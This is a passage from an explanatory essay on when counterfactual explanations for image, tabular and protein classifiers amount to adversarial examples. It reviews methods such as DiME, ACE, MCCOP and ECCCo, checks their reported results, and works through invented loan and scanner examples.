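A more recent method, ECED, chooses where to make changes before the search begins. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, compute a heat map of the pixels that matter most for the original prediction, then set the gradient to zero everywhere else. The remaining gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the full one, so a small enough descent step using it still lowers the loss.

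Limiting the search to one region forces larger changes there, just as limiting the invented protein to five positions did. It also makes some searches fail. In a test on 100 images, ECED flipped every prediction with its usual heat-map threshold, but only 95 with a stricter threshold that left a smaller region. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead uses the classifier's gradients to set adaptive masks.

Unlike DiME and ACE, ECED gives its diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, a text prompt that names the target class, such as "A photo of a cheetah." When spots appear on a cougar's face, some may therefore come from the prompt instead of the classifier. Luu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method, DVCE, which relies on a second, robust classifier that can obscure what the original classifier contributed.

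### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise limits visible changes and can let a faint pattern survive the filter, while too much makes the diffusion model start to produce a different face. Jeanneret and colleagues tested three noise levels for DiME on the smile task.

| Noise steps, out of 200 | Flip rate | FID (lower is better) | Pixel distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 20.2 | 0.041 |
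| 60 | 97.9% | 20.9 | 0.043 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 23.2 | 0.048 |

More noise made it easier to flip the prediction, but the images were less realistic and further from the original. Jeanneret and colleagues didn't test whether the images also flipped another model's prediction, so the table doesn't show whether more noise also prevented adversarial results.

Running DiME without any guidance, only adding the noise and removing it, flipped 8.6% of the predictions. So at this noise level the diffusion model can change a prediction by itself, and the predictor's gradient may have contributed little to some successful counterfactuals.

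ACE adds less noise than DiME, partly to avoid changing the class by accident. As a result, its counterfactuals vary less across repeated runs on the same photograph. But some of DiME's variety comes from the background, which shouldn't change.

### The protein algorithm

Kłos and colleagues call their method MCCOP. It works on CHEAP embeddings, and its diffusion model, DiMA, learned from the embeddings of real proteins. The predictor is the smoothed one. Starting from the original embedding z₀, each round of the search has six steps:

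1. Compute the loss log(1 + e^(2.2 − s · f(z))) + 0.1 · ‖z − z₀‖², where s is 1 or −1 depending on the target class. The first term shrinks as the predictor becomes more confident in the target class, and the second penalises distance from the original.
2. Measure the sensitivity of each position in the protein, which is the length of the loss gradient in that position's row.
3. Take the five most sensitive rows and move them against their gradient, multiplied by a learning rate of 0.5.
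4. Reset all the other rows to their original values.
5. Add noise to the whole embedding, denoise it with DiMA, and blend the two versions: 0.7 times the embedding before this step plus 0.3 times the denoised one.
6. Stop if the predictor is at least 95% confident in the target class and the decoded sequence differs from the original.

If the search doesn't stop within 50 rounds, it returns the last embedding, even if that embedding fails the test in step 6.

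The five rows can change from one round to the next. A row that drops out of the top five goes back to its original value, so mutations don't accumulate at positions that no longer matter for the prediction. A protein engineer can also choose the rows by hand, for example to protect the part of an enzyme that carries out its reaction.

The blend is a weaker safeguard than ACE's filter because MCCOP's predictor receives an embedding that is 70% unfiltered, while ACE computes its loss on the filtered image alone. If the gradient adds the same amount g of a faint pattern in every round, and DiMA removes the pattern completely from its own output, 0.7g remains in the blend after one round. After two rounds, 0.7 × (0.7g + g) = 1.19g remains, and the amount eventually levels off at 0.7g / 0.3, or about 2.3g.

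The blend therefore stops a faint pattern from growing without limit but does not remove it. If 2.3g is enough to flip the prediction, the search can still succeed by using that pattern. Replacing the embedding entirely with the denoised one would prevent this build-up, but Kłos and colleagues found that doing so made the search unstable.

### Results on proteins

The table compares MCCOP with the two baselines that mutate sequences directly. The random-mutation baseline is a form of hill climbing, since it keeps a mutation only if the predictor's confidence in the target class rises. The last column gives the average number of mutations in successful counterfactuals.

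| Task | Method | Success rate | Adversarial rate | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | MCCOP | 1.00 | 0.03 | 2.32 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 0.55 | 0.00 | 7.76 |
| | Hill climbing | 0.23 | 0.00 | 9.46 |
| Fluorescence | MCCOP | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 5.37 |
| | Hill climbing | 0.13 | 0.00 | 7.79 |
| Enzyme activity | MCCOP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2.46 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 0.17 | 0.00 | 6.24 |
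| | Hill climbing | 0.03 | 0.00 | 10.91 |

For stability and enzyme activity, MCCOP succeeded every time and needed far fewer mutations. However, the hill-climbing baseline is fairly easy to beat. It tries 50 random mutations, while a fluorescent protein of average length has about 4,500 possible single mutations. It also never undoes an accepted mutation, which helps explain its high mutation counts. The genetic algorithm's mutation count depends partly on a penalty that the user sets, as Kłos and colleagues acknowledge.

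For fluorescence, MCCOP succeeded in 19% of cases, fewer than the genetic algorithm's average of 36%. That average is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over three runs. Kłos and colleagues suggest that five positions may be too few to restore the precise arrangement around the part of the protein that emits light. Yet they report that allowing more positions raised success only marginally. Both could be true if the extra positions helped mainly with fluorescence, but Kłos and colleagues don't give separate figures for each task.

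Allowing fewer than five positions made many searches fail. Removing the diffusion step significantly lowered the pLDDT score, a structure-prediction model's confidence in the shape it predicts for a protein. Removing the smoothing raised the adversarial rate. These results suggest that the diffusion model mainly keeps the proteins plausible, while the smoothing does more to stop them from decoding back to the original. On the artificial Square images, however, Bender and colleagues found that removing the generative model made most of the flips adversarial.

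MCCOP's proteins had significantly higher pLDDT scores than those of both baselines on all three tasks. Fewer mutations would keep a protein closer to its original structure, so Kłos and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to counterfactuals with exactly three mutations. MCCOP's proteins still resembled the originals more closely than the baselines' did in predicted structure and chemical properties. All of these measures come from computer models.

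### Why so few results decode to the original

The adversarial rate is low largely because the stopping rule ends a search early only when it has found a sequence that differs from the original. The remaining 1% to 3% must be searches that ran for all 50 rounds and ended with a confident prediction but an unchanged sequence.

The plain gradient search had no such rule. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to both methods and let the plain search continue until an amino acid changed. The plain search might still fail, or it might find mutations that make no biological sense, but either result would be more informative about the diffusion model than the existing comparison.

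MCCOP's gradient steps are also probably much shorter than the baseline's, even though its learning rate is 0.5 and the baseline's is 0.01. The baseline uses Adam, which moves each number by about 0.01 per step. A stability protein has 46,100 numbers, so a whole step is about 2.1 long. MCCOP instead multiplies the gradient by 0.5. The smoothed stability predictor's gradient has an average length of 0.36, so a step is on average at most about 0.18 long, even if the whole gradient falls within the five chosen rows.

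These steps may even be too short to explain MCCOP's success. Kłos and colleagues report that MCCOP stopped after a median of 2 to 10 steps. A step of 0.18 along a gradient of length 0.36 raises the logit by about 0.065, so ten steps would raise it by about 0.65. But every search starts with a logit below zero and has to reach 2.944, the logit for 95% confidence.

The gradient may become much steeper during the search, though the smoothing limits its length to roughly 1. At that length, each step could raise the logit by about 0.5, so a few steps might be enough if nearly all of the gradient fell within the five rows.

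Another possibility is that the diffusion model causes much of the change. DiMA can't reproduce an embedding perfectly. If noise and denoising changed each of the 46,100 numbers by 0.05, the embedding would move a distance of about 10.7. The blend would keep 30% of that, or 3.2, which is almost 18 times as long as the gradient step. Changes in the other rows disappear at the next reset, but changes in the five chosen rows can build up from round to round. The diffusion model would then largely determine the new amino acids at the positions the predictor selects.

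The positions of the mutations fit both explanations. In the fluorescent proteins, MCCOP's mutations cluster around the light-emitting part, at positions 63 to 69 and in the surrounding strands. In the enzyme, they cluster where it binds to a partner protein. The baselines spread their mutations almost evenly. This is good evidence that the predictor's gradient finds sensible positions, but it doesn't show what determines the amino acids there.

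A simple control would be to choose the five rows as usual and let the diffusion model change them without the gradient step. DiME's unguided run, a control of this kind, flipped 8.6% of predictions. If MCCOP often succeeded without the gradient step, its mutations would reflect DiMA's model of typical proteins more than what the predictor has learned. Kłos and colleagues don't report this control.

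### Whether the mutated protein flips the prediction

MCCOP counts a success when the prediction flips at the optimised embedding, without re-encoding the mutated sequence. Suppose the search changes the amino acid at position 12 and also slightly shifts many other numbers in the embedding. Step 6 accepts the result because the predictor is confident and the sequence is new. But the small shifts alone might have flipped the prediction. The mutated protein would lack those shifts when encoded, so it could get the original prediction. A protein engineer who made it would then be testing a mutation that doesn't change the prediction.

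The adversarial rate of 1% to 3% doesn't include any of these cases, so the true share of misleading results could be higher. Checking for them should add only around 2% to MCCOP's running time, because it means encoding one finished counterfactual per protein. Hill climbing takes about as long per protein as MCCOP, and it spends most of that time encoding up to 50 candidates.

Some counterfactuals matched known proteins of the target class, which is somewhat reassuring. The 16 matches for fluorescence make up about 4% of the roughly 420 successful searches, while the 18 for enzyme activity and 4 for stability are less than 1% of the successes on those tasks. Most possible mutants are missing from the datasets, so a low number of matches doesn't mean the other counterfactuals are wrong.

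Kłos and colleagues say that several of the matches come from the held-out test data. The others may come from the data used to train the predictor, which would make them weaker evidence.

However, they report only the matches in the target class. MCCOP may also have produced known proteins that measurements place in the original class, which would be failed counterfactuals. Sixteen correct matches would be impressive alongside two failures but not alongside fifty. Since the code and datasets are public, other researchers could count both kinds of match without making any proteins.

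## Whether an adversarial counterfactual is a false explanation

The refused loan applicant from the earlier example would have got the loan with two more pets. Anyone with access to the predictor can confirm this by entering the new number. But two more pets would not make the applicant more likely to repay. An adversarial counterfactual can therefore describe the predictor correctly and still be wrong about the real outcome. Part of the disagreement over its value comes from confusing the predictor with the outcome it predicts.

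Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement about the predictor. They compare this to explaining why a person believes something, when the belief itself need not be true. If someone trusts a colleague for being a Capricorn, then "you wouldn't trust her if she were a Leo" correctly explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

By this definition, an adversarial image is a correct explanation whenever it flips the prediction. Wachter and colleagues still don't want to rely on such images. They doubt that the images are realistic, and they object that the usual attacks measure distance badly, favouring tiny changes to many variables over a few changes that a person can follow.

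### Distance, realism and meaning

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift reject both objections. They answer the point about distance by citing an attack that changes a single pixel, which was enough to make a network choose at least one wrong class for most images. The change is as sparse as it could be, and people can see it, but it explains nothing. They answer the point about realism by noting that adversarial images still work when printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they are clearly possible.

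Their reply on realism is the weaker one. A printed adversarial image exists, but only because someone ran a search to make it, and it may be very unlike the images the predictor normally receives.

Browne and Swift argue that the real difference is whether the changed numbers mean something to people, as an applicant's income does and the redness of one pixel doesn't. They suggest that counterfactuals for images could instead refer to units inside the network. For example, a network might have labelled a picture "car" instead of "building" if its unit for hubcaps had been more active. This works only if the units have clear meanings, but Browne and Swift mention one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

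The pets are a counterexample, because everyone knows what a pet is and the applicant can still use pets to cheat. Freiesleben makes a similar point about tabular data, where researchers have built adversarial examples by changing features that experts consider irrelevant. Other researchers have produced counterfactual images that seem meaningful without naming any concepts. So meaning affects whether a person can understand a change, but it doesn't determine whether the change is adversarial.

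### Misclassification

For Freiesleben, the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image that has a true label. Given a picture of a 3, we can still look for the most similar picture that it labels 9, but that picture will really show a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

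Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. An adversarial example only has to be within a chosen distance of the original, but its new prediction must be wrong. One input can meet both definitions, so an adversarial example can still be an explanation. Freiesleben considers wrong predictions desirable when the aim is to contest a decision or find a bug. For example, when a classifier labels a face "smiling" because the watermark is more opaque, the counterfactual shows that the watermark caused the wrong prediction.

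By this criterion, a flip without a meaningful change isn't always adversarial. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a smiling face "not smiling", and invisible noise flips the label to "smiling". The new prediction is correct, so the result isn't adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, but the noise is still uninformative. This case can't arise in the protein study, which excluded proteins that the predictor had misclassified.

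The protein study raises a different question about whether an embedding has a true label at all. If an embedding takes the label of the protein it decodes to, every result of the plain gradient search was adversarial. If only the embeddings of real proteins have labels, the definition may not apply to any of those results.

Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest one, because unnecessary changes can look like causes. If an applicant's counterfactual changes her gender as well as her income, she will probably conclude that gender mattered, even if it had no effect. The plain protein search kept the embedding with the most confident prediction instead of the nearest one that flipped the prediction, so by this standard its results aren't strictly counterfactuals.

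A counterfactual that isn't adversarial can still be bad advice. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant learns that she needs a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she achieves both, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age or because it now uses a different algorithm. The counterfactual was still true of the predictor when she received it.

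### How similar the two kinds of result are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared counterfactual searches with attacks directly. Their main theorems assume that the logit is a weighted sum near the original input, with weights w. If the search aims to raise the logit by m, and λ is the weight on a squared distance penalty, the method of Wachter and colleagues changes the input by

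m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

*DeepFool* changes the input by −f(x) · w / ‖w‖². An attack by Carlini and Wagner changes it by c · w, where c is a setting of the attack. All three changes point in the same direction and differ only in length.

For the refused applicant, *DeepFool* adds 0.96 units of income and 0.72 pets. The counterfactual search, with a target logit of 0 and λ of 0.1, adds 0.90 units of income and 0.68 pets. The two results are about 0.07 apart.

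Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on such gaps. For *DeepFool*, the limit is

‖ (m/λ) · (I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) + (f(x) / ‖w‖²) · I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. For the applicant this comes to about 17.6, some 240 times the actual gap. Reducing λ to 0.01 shrinks the gap to 0.008 but raises the limit to 186. The limit is valid, but here it's too loose to show that the two results are similar.

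They also give a value of λ at which the results should coincide exactly, ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but their algebra mistakenly drops a factor of 1/λ. For the applicant, this value would be about 2.8, and the search would then raise the logit by only 0.54 of the 1.5 needed. The results coincide only as λ approaches zero. The broader conclusion still holds, because the procedure of Wachter and colleagues keeps reducing the relative weight of the distance until the prediction is close enough to the target.

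The experiments are better evidence of similarity. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three datasets about people, covering income, bail and credit. Every gap stayed within its limit. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The table gives the average correlations for the neural network on the income data, where 1 means identical rankings.

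| Counterfactual method | Carlini and Wagner's attack | *DeepFool* | Natural adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial examples method both search the latent space of a generative model. The methods therefore group by whether they use such a model rather than by whether they were designed to explain a classifier or attack it. But the correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both methods the same decoder, which makes their objectives identical when every feature is free to change.

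None of these comparisons uses true labels, so they don't show how many of the counterfactuals were adversarial in Freiesleben's sense. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. In the loan applicant's case, they partly are. *DeepFool* raises the logit by 1.5, of which 0.96 comes from income, which may well affect repayment, and 0.54 comes from pets.

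### An invented scanner

The strongest argument for showing people adversarial counterfactuals is that predictors sometimes rely on fragile features that are predictive in the data. When they do, a method that removes those features from its explanations gives a wrong impression of the predictor.

Consider an invented example. A hospital has two scanners and sends most of its seriously ill patients to scanner A, which leaves a fine noise pattern on every image. People can't see the pattern, but a predictor trained on the hospital's images learns to use it:

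logit = 4 × pattern + 2 × shadow − 3

The pattern is 1 for scanner A and 0 for scanner B, and the shadow is the width in centimetres of a dark spot on the lung. For a patient with a 0.5 cm shadow scanned on scanner B, the logit is −2, so the predictor gives a 12% probability of disease.

The shortest change that flips the prediction raises the pattern by 0.4 and the shadow by 0.2 cm. The logit rises by 2 points, 1.6 of which come from the pattern. A doctor looking at the new image would hardly notice a difference and might dismiss the change as adversarial noise.

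Now suppose the search runs every image through a denoising filter that erases the pattern. The only remaining way to flip the prediction is to widen the shadow to 1.5 cm. The resulting counterfactual is realistic, easy to understand and true of the predictor. But the doctor may conclude that the predictor relies only on the shadow, and be unprepared when the hospital starts sending healthy patients to scanner A. A patient there with the same 0.5 cm shadow gets a logit of 2, or an 88% predicted probability of disease.

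The filtered counterfactual is true, but it leaves out the feature that matters most for this patient. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a counterfactual leaving a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, although one that changes it is evidence that the decision depends on race.

In this example, filtering an unaltered image from scanner A would reveal the problem, because the logit would fall from 2 to −2 and the prediction would flip before any search began. People who use a filter should consider that such a flip may reflect a problem with the predictor, and not only that the filter is too strong.

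A real predictor would probably also respond to meaningless directions that training never constrained, so the unfiltered counterfactual would mix these with the scanner's pattern, and the doctor couldn't tell them apart by eye. An auditor could look for the same pattern in real images from scanner A, or in a second predictor trained from different random weights. The scanner's pattern should appear in both, unlike directions left over from random weights.

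Another option is to show several counterfactuals. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta et al., 2022) describes a method that gives the user a set of counterfactuals balancing realism, the size of the change and the effect on the predictor's output. For the scanner, one image in the set could change the pattern and another the shadow. But the method creates all the images with a GAN, so the pattern could appear only if the GAN had learned to reproduce it.

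### Faithfulness and plausibility

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object more generally to outside generators. They argue that methods with their own image encoders and generators neglect the classifier's features and decision boundaries, which the explanation is supposed to describe.

The Mirror-CFE method starts from the features just before the classifier's last layer. The boundary between two classes is flat in this feature space, so the method treats it as a mirror. It moves the original image's features straight across the boundary to their reflection, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. A trained network then turns points along this path into images.

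That network is also a generator, and Chowdhury and colleagues train it to produce realistic images, so part of their complaint applies to their own method. When they rewarded the network for keeping images close to the original, it began to add invisible noise that flipped the classification, which was the problem they wanted to avoid. They replaced this reward with one that makes distances between images roughly match the distances between their features.

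Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) distinguish plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. A counterfactual is plausible if it could be a real example of the target class, and faithful if it could be an example of that class as the model has learned it. Flipping the prediction guarantees neither. They used three methods to change a classifier's prediction for a handwritten 9 to a 7, and the classifier was highly confident in all three results. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, another returned what looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more plausible digit. They note that the REVISE image may be plausible because of the generator rather than the classifier.

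To measure faithfulness, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's logit for the target class, adding a little noise each time. They treat the results as samples of what the model has learned, and score a counterfactual as more faithful the closer it is to these samples. Their own method, ECCCo, needs no generator. It adds two terms to the usual objective, one that rewards a high logit for the target class and one that penalises uncertain predictions.

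The table shows their results for California housing data, where lower numbers are better in both columns. The second group of models was also trained to generate data, which should help them represent each class more realistically.

| Models | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
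| Networks that also generate data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo produced the most faithful counterfactuals and the least plausible ones. For the networks that also generate data, ECCCo and REVISE were about equally faithful and both fairly plausible. This supports the view of Altmeyer and colleagues that faithfulness and plausibility conflict mainly when the model has learned something unrealistic. In that case, an implausible counterfactual can be a useful warning about the model.

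The size of ECCCo's advantage is harder to judge, because ECCCo's objective rewards high target logits and so does the procedure that produces the comparison samples. The advantage was also very small on handwritten digits, where unfaithfulness for an ordinary network was 0.243 with ECCCo, 0.248 with REVISE and 0.247 with the method of Wachter and colleagues.

A deeper problem with this definition of faithfulness is that the same counterfactual could get very different scores for two classifiers that always agree. A classifier with one logit per class computes probabilities from the differences between its logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, even if that amount varies from input to input. But varying the amount between inputs would change the samples used to measure faithfulness.

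The measure also depends on what the model treats as typical of a class, but a person might want to know what changes a particular prediction. An adversarial image close to the original can correctly show that a faint pattern flips the prediction, even if the image is far from the model's typical 7.

### Local quirks and broad shortcuts

Bender and colleagues want counterfactuals to show more than realistic changes, but not everything the predictor responds to. They prefer a poor-quality image that correctly reveals a feature to a beautiful one that doesn't, especially if the predictor relies on a shortcut such as the background. But they also want to exclude responses that occur only near one input and don't reflect how the predictor behaves more widely. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they would rather change the mouth clearly than find a faint combination of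 unrelated pixels with the same effect.

Results from Bender and colleagues suggest that smoothing doesn't have to hide a shortcut. On the Square images, the predictor relied mainly on background brightness. The team counted how often each method's counterfactuals changed this dominant feature, relative to how often it dominated. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. On the tissue images, SCE and FastDiME both scored about 65%, while ACE scored 13% and DiME 2%. However, the background fills much of a Square image, so the Square test provides little evidence about faint features.

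The scanner's pattern would be a harder test. The invented logit rises steadily with the pattern, so averaging the gradient over nearby images would leave the response to it unchanged. In that sense the pattern is a broad feature of the predictor, and SCE's principle would keep it. But SCE also trains its surrogate to ignore small changes and searches through a diffusion model, and either could remove the pattern.

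Conversely, weights left over from a random start can produce a steady response that has nothing to do with the data, and averaging wouldn't remove it. Whether a response is local or broad therefore doesn't determine whether the predictor learned it from real examples.

Checking a counterfactual with a second model doesn't fully settle this either. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that some adversarial changes transfer to other models. It proposes a study in which people judge unfiltered counterfactuals without knowing which method made them. This could show which changes people understand, but participants would probably reject the scanner's pattern even if the predictor relied on it heavily.

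### When the result decodes to the original

The applicant could declare two more pets, but nobody could make the change that the plain gradient search found in the protein study, because no protein has the optimised embedding.

In normal use, the predictor receives E(x), the embedding of a protein x. If the decoder recovers every protein correctly, the optimised embedding z* can't be the embedding of any protein. The decoder returns the original protein from z*, so the only protein z* could embed is the original, whose embedding is z₀. But the predictor gives z* and z₀ different predictions, so they must be different embeddings.

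The real decoder is sometimes wrong, so z* could be the encoding of a mutant that it decodes as the original. This is very unlikely, because there are only finitely many proteins of a given length and the search can stop anywhere in a continuous space.

The predictor would predict that the protein is stable if it received the embedding z*, but encoding the decoded sequence again restores the original prediction. The decoded sequence is therefore a false explanation for a protein engineer who wants to know which mutations would help, whether or not other adversarial counterfactuals are false explanations too.

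An adversarial counterfactual gives a true statement about errors in the embedding. Counterfactual explanations borrow from David Lewis's account, in which we judge an "if" by imagining the world most like ours where it holds. In this case, the protein and the encoder would be the same in that world, so something must have altered the embedding before it reached the predictor. The search shows that a small alteration of the right kind is enough to change the prediction.

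If the encoder passes its output straight to the predictor, this hardly matters. It could matter more if someone stores the embeddings, perhaps to avoid rerunning the slow encoder, and rounds the numbers to save space. Even then, rounding errors mostly cancel out. By the earlier estimate, shifting each number by about 0.005 in the worst direction could take the fluorescence predictor from 5% to 95% confidence, a logit change of 5.9. Random errors of that size would typically change the logit by only about 0.01.

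Compression is riskier because its errors aren't random. A compressed embedding may keep everything the decoder needs to identify the amino acids while losing something the predictor uses. Checking that it still decodes to the right protein wouldn't reveal this loss. A better check is to compare the predictions before and after compression.

The sensitivity matters most when people edit embeddings directly. A protein designer might generate thousands of new embeddings and keep those with the highest predicted stability. This would favour embeddings that score well because of the predictor's quirks, and the designer would find out only after decoding them, encoding the sequences again and repeating the predictions. Someone with access to a database of embeddings could also deliberately alter one to change its prediction, and an auditor who decoded it would find the original protein.

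In the optimised prompts of Khashabi and colleagues, for example, the edited embeddings are the real input. The language model receives those exact vectors whenever someone uses the prompt, so their effect on its answers is real and only the decoded text is misleading.
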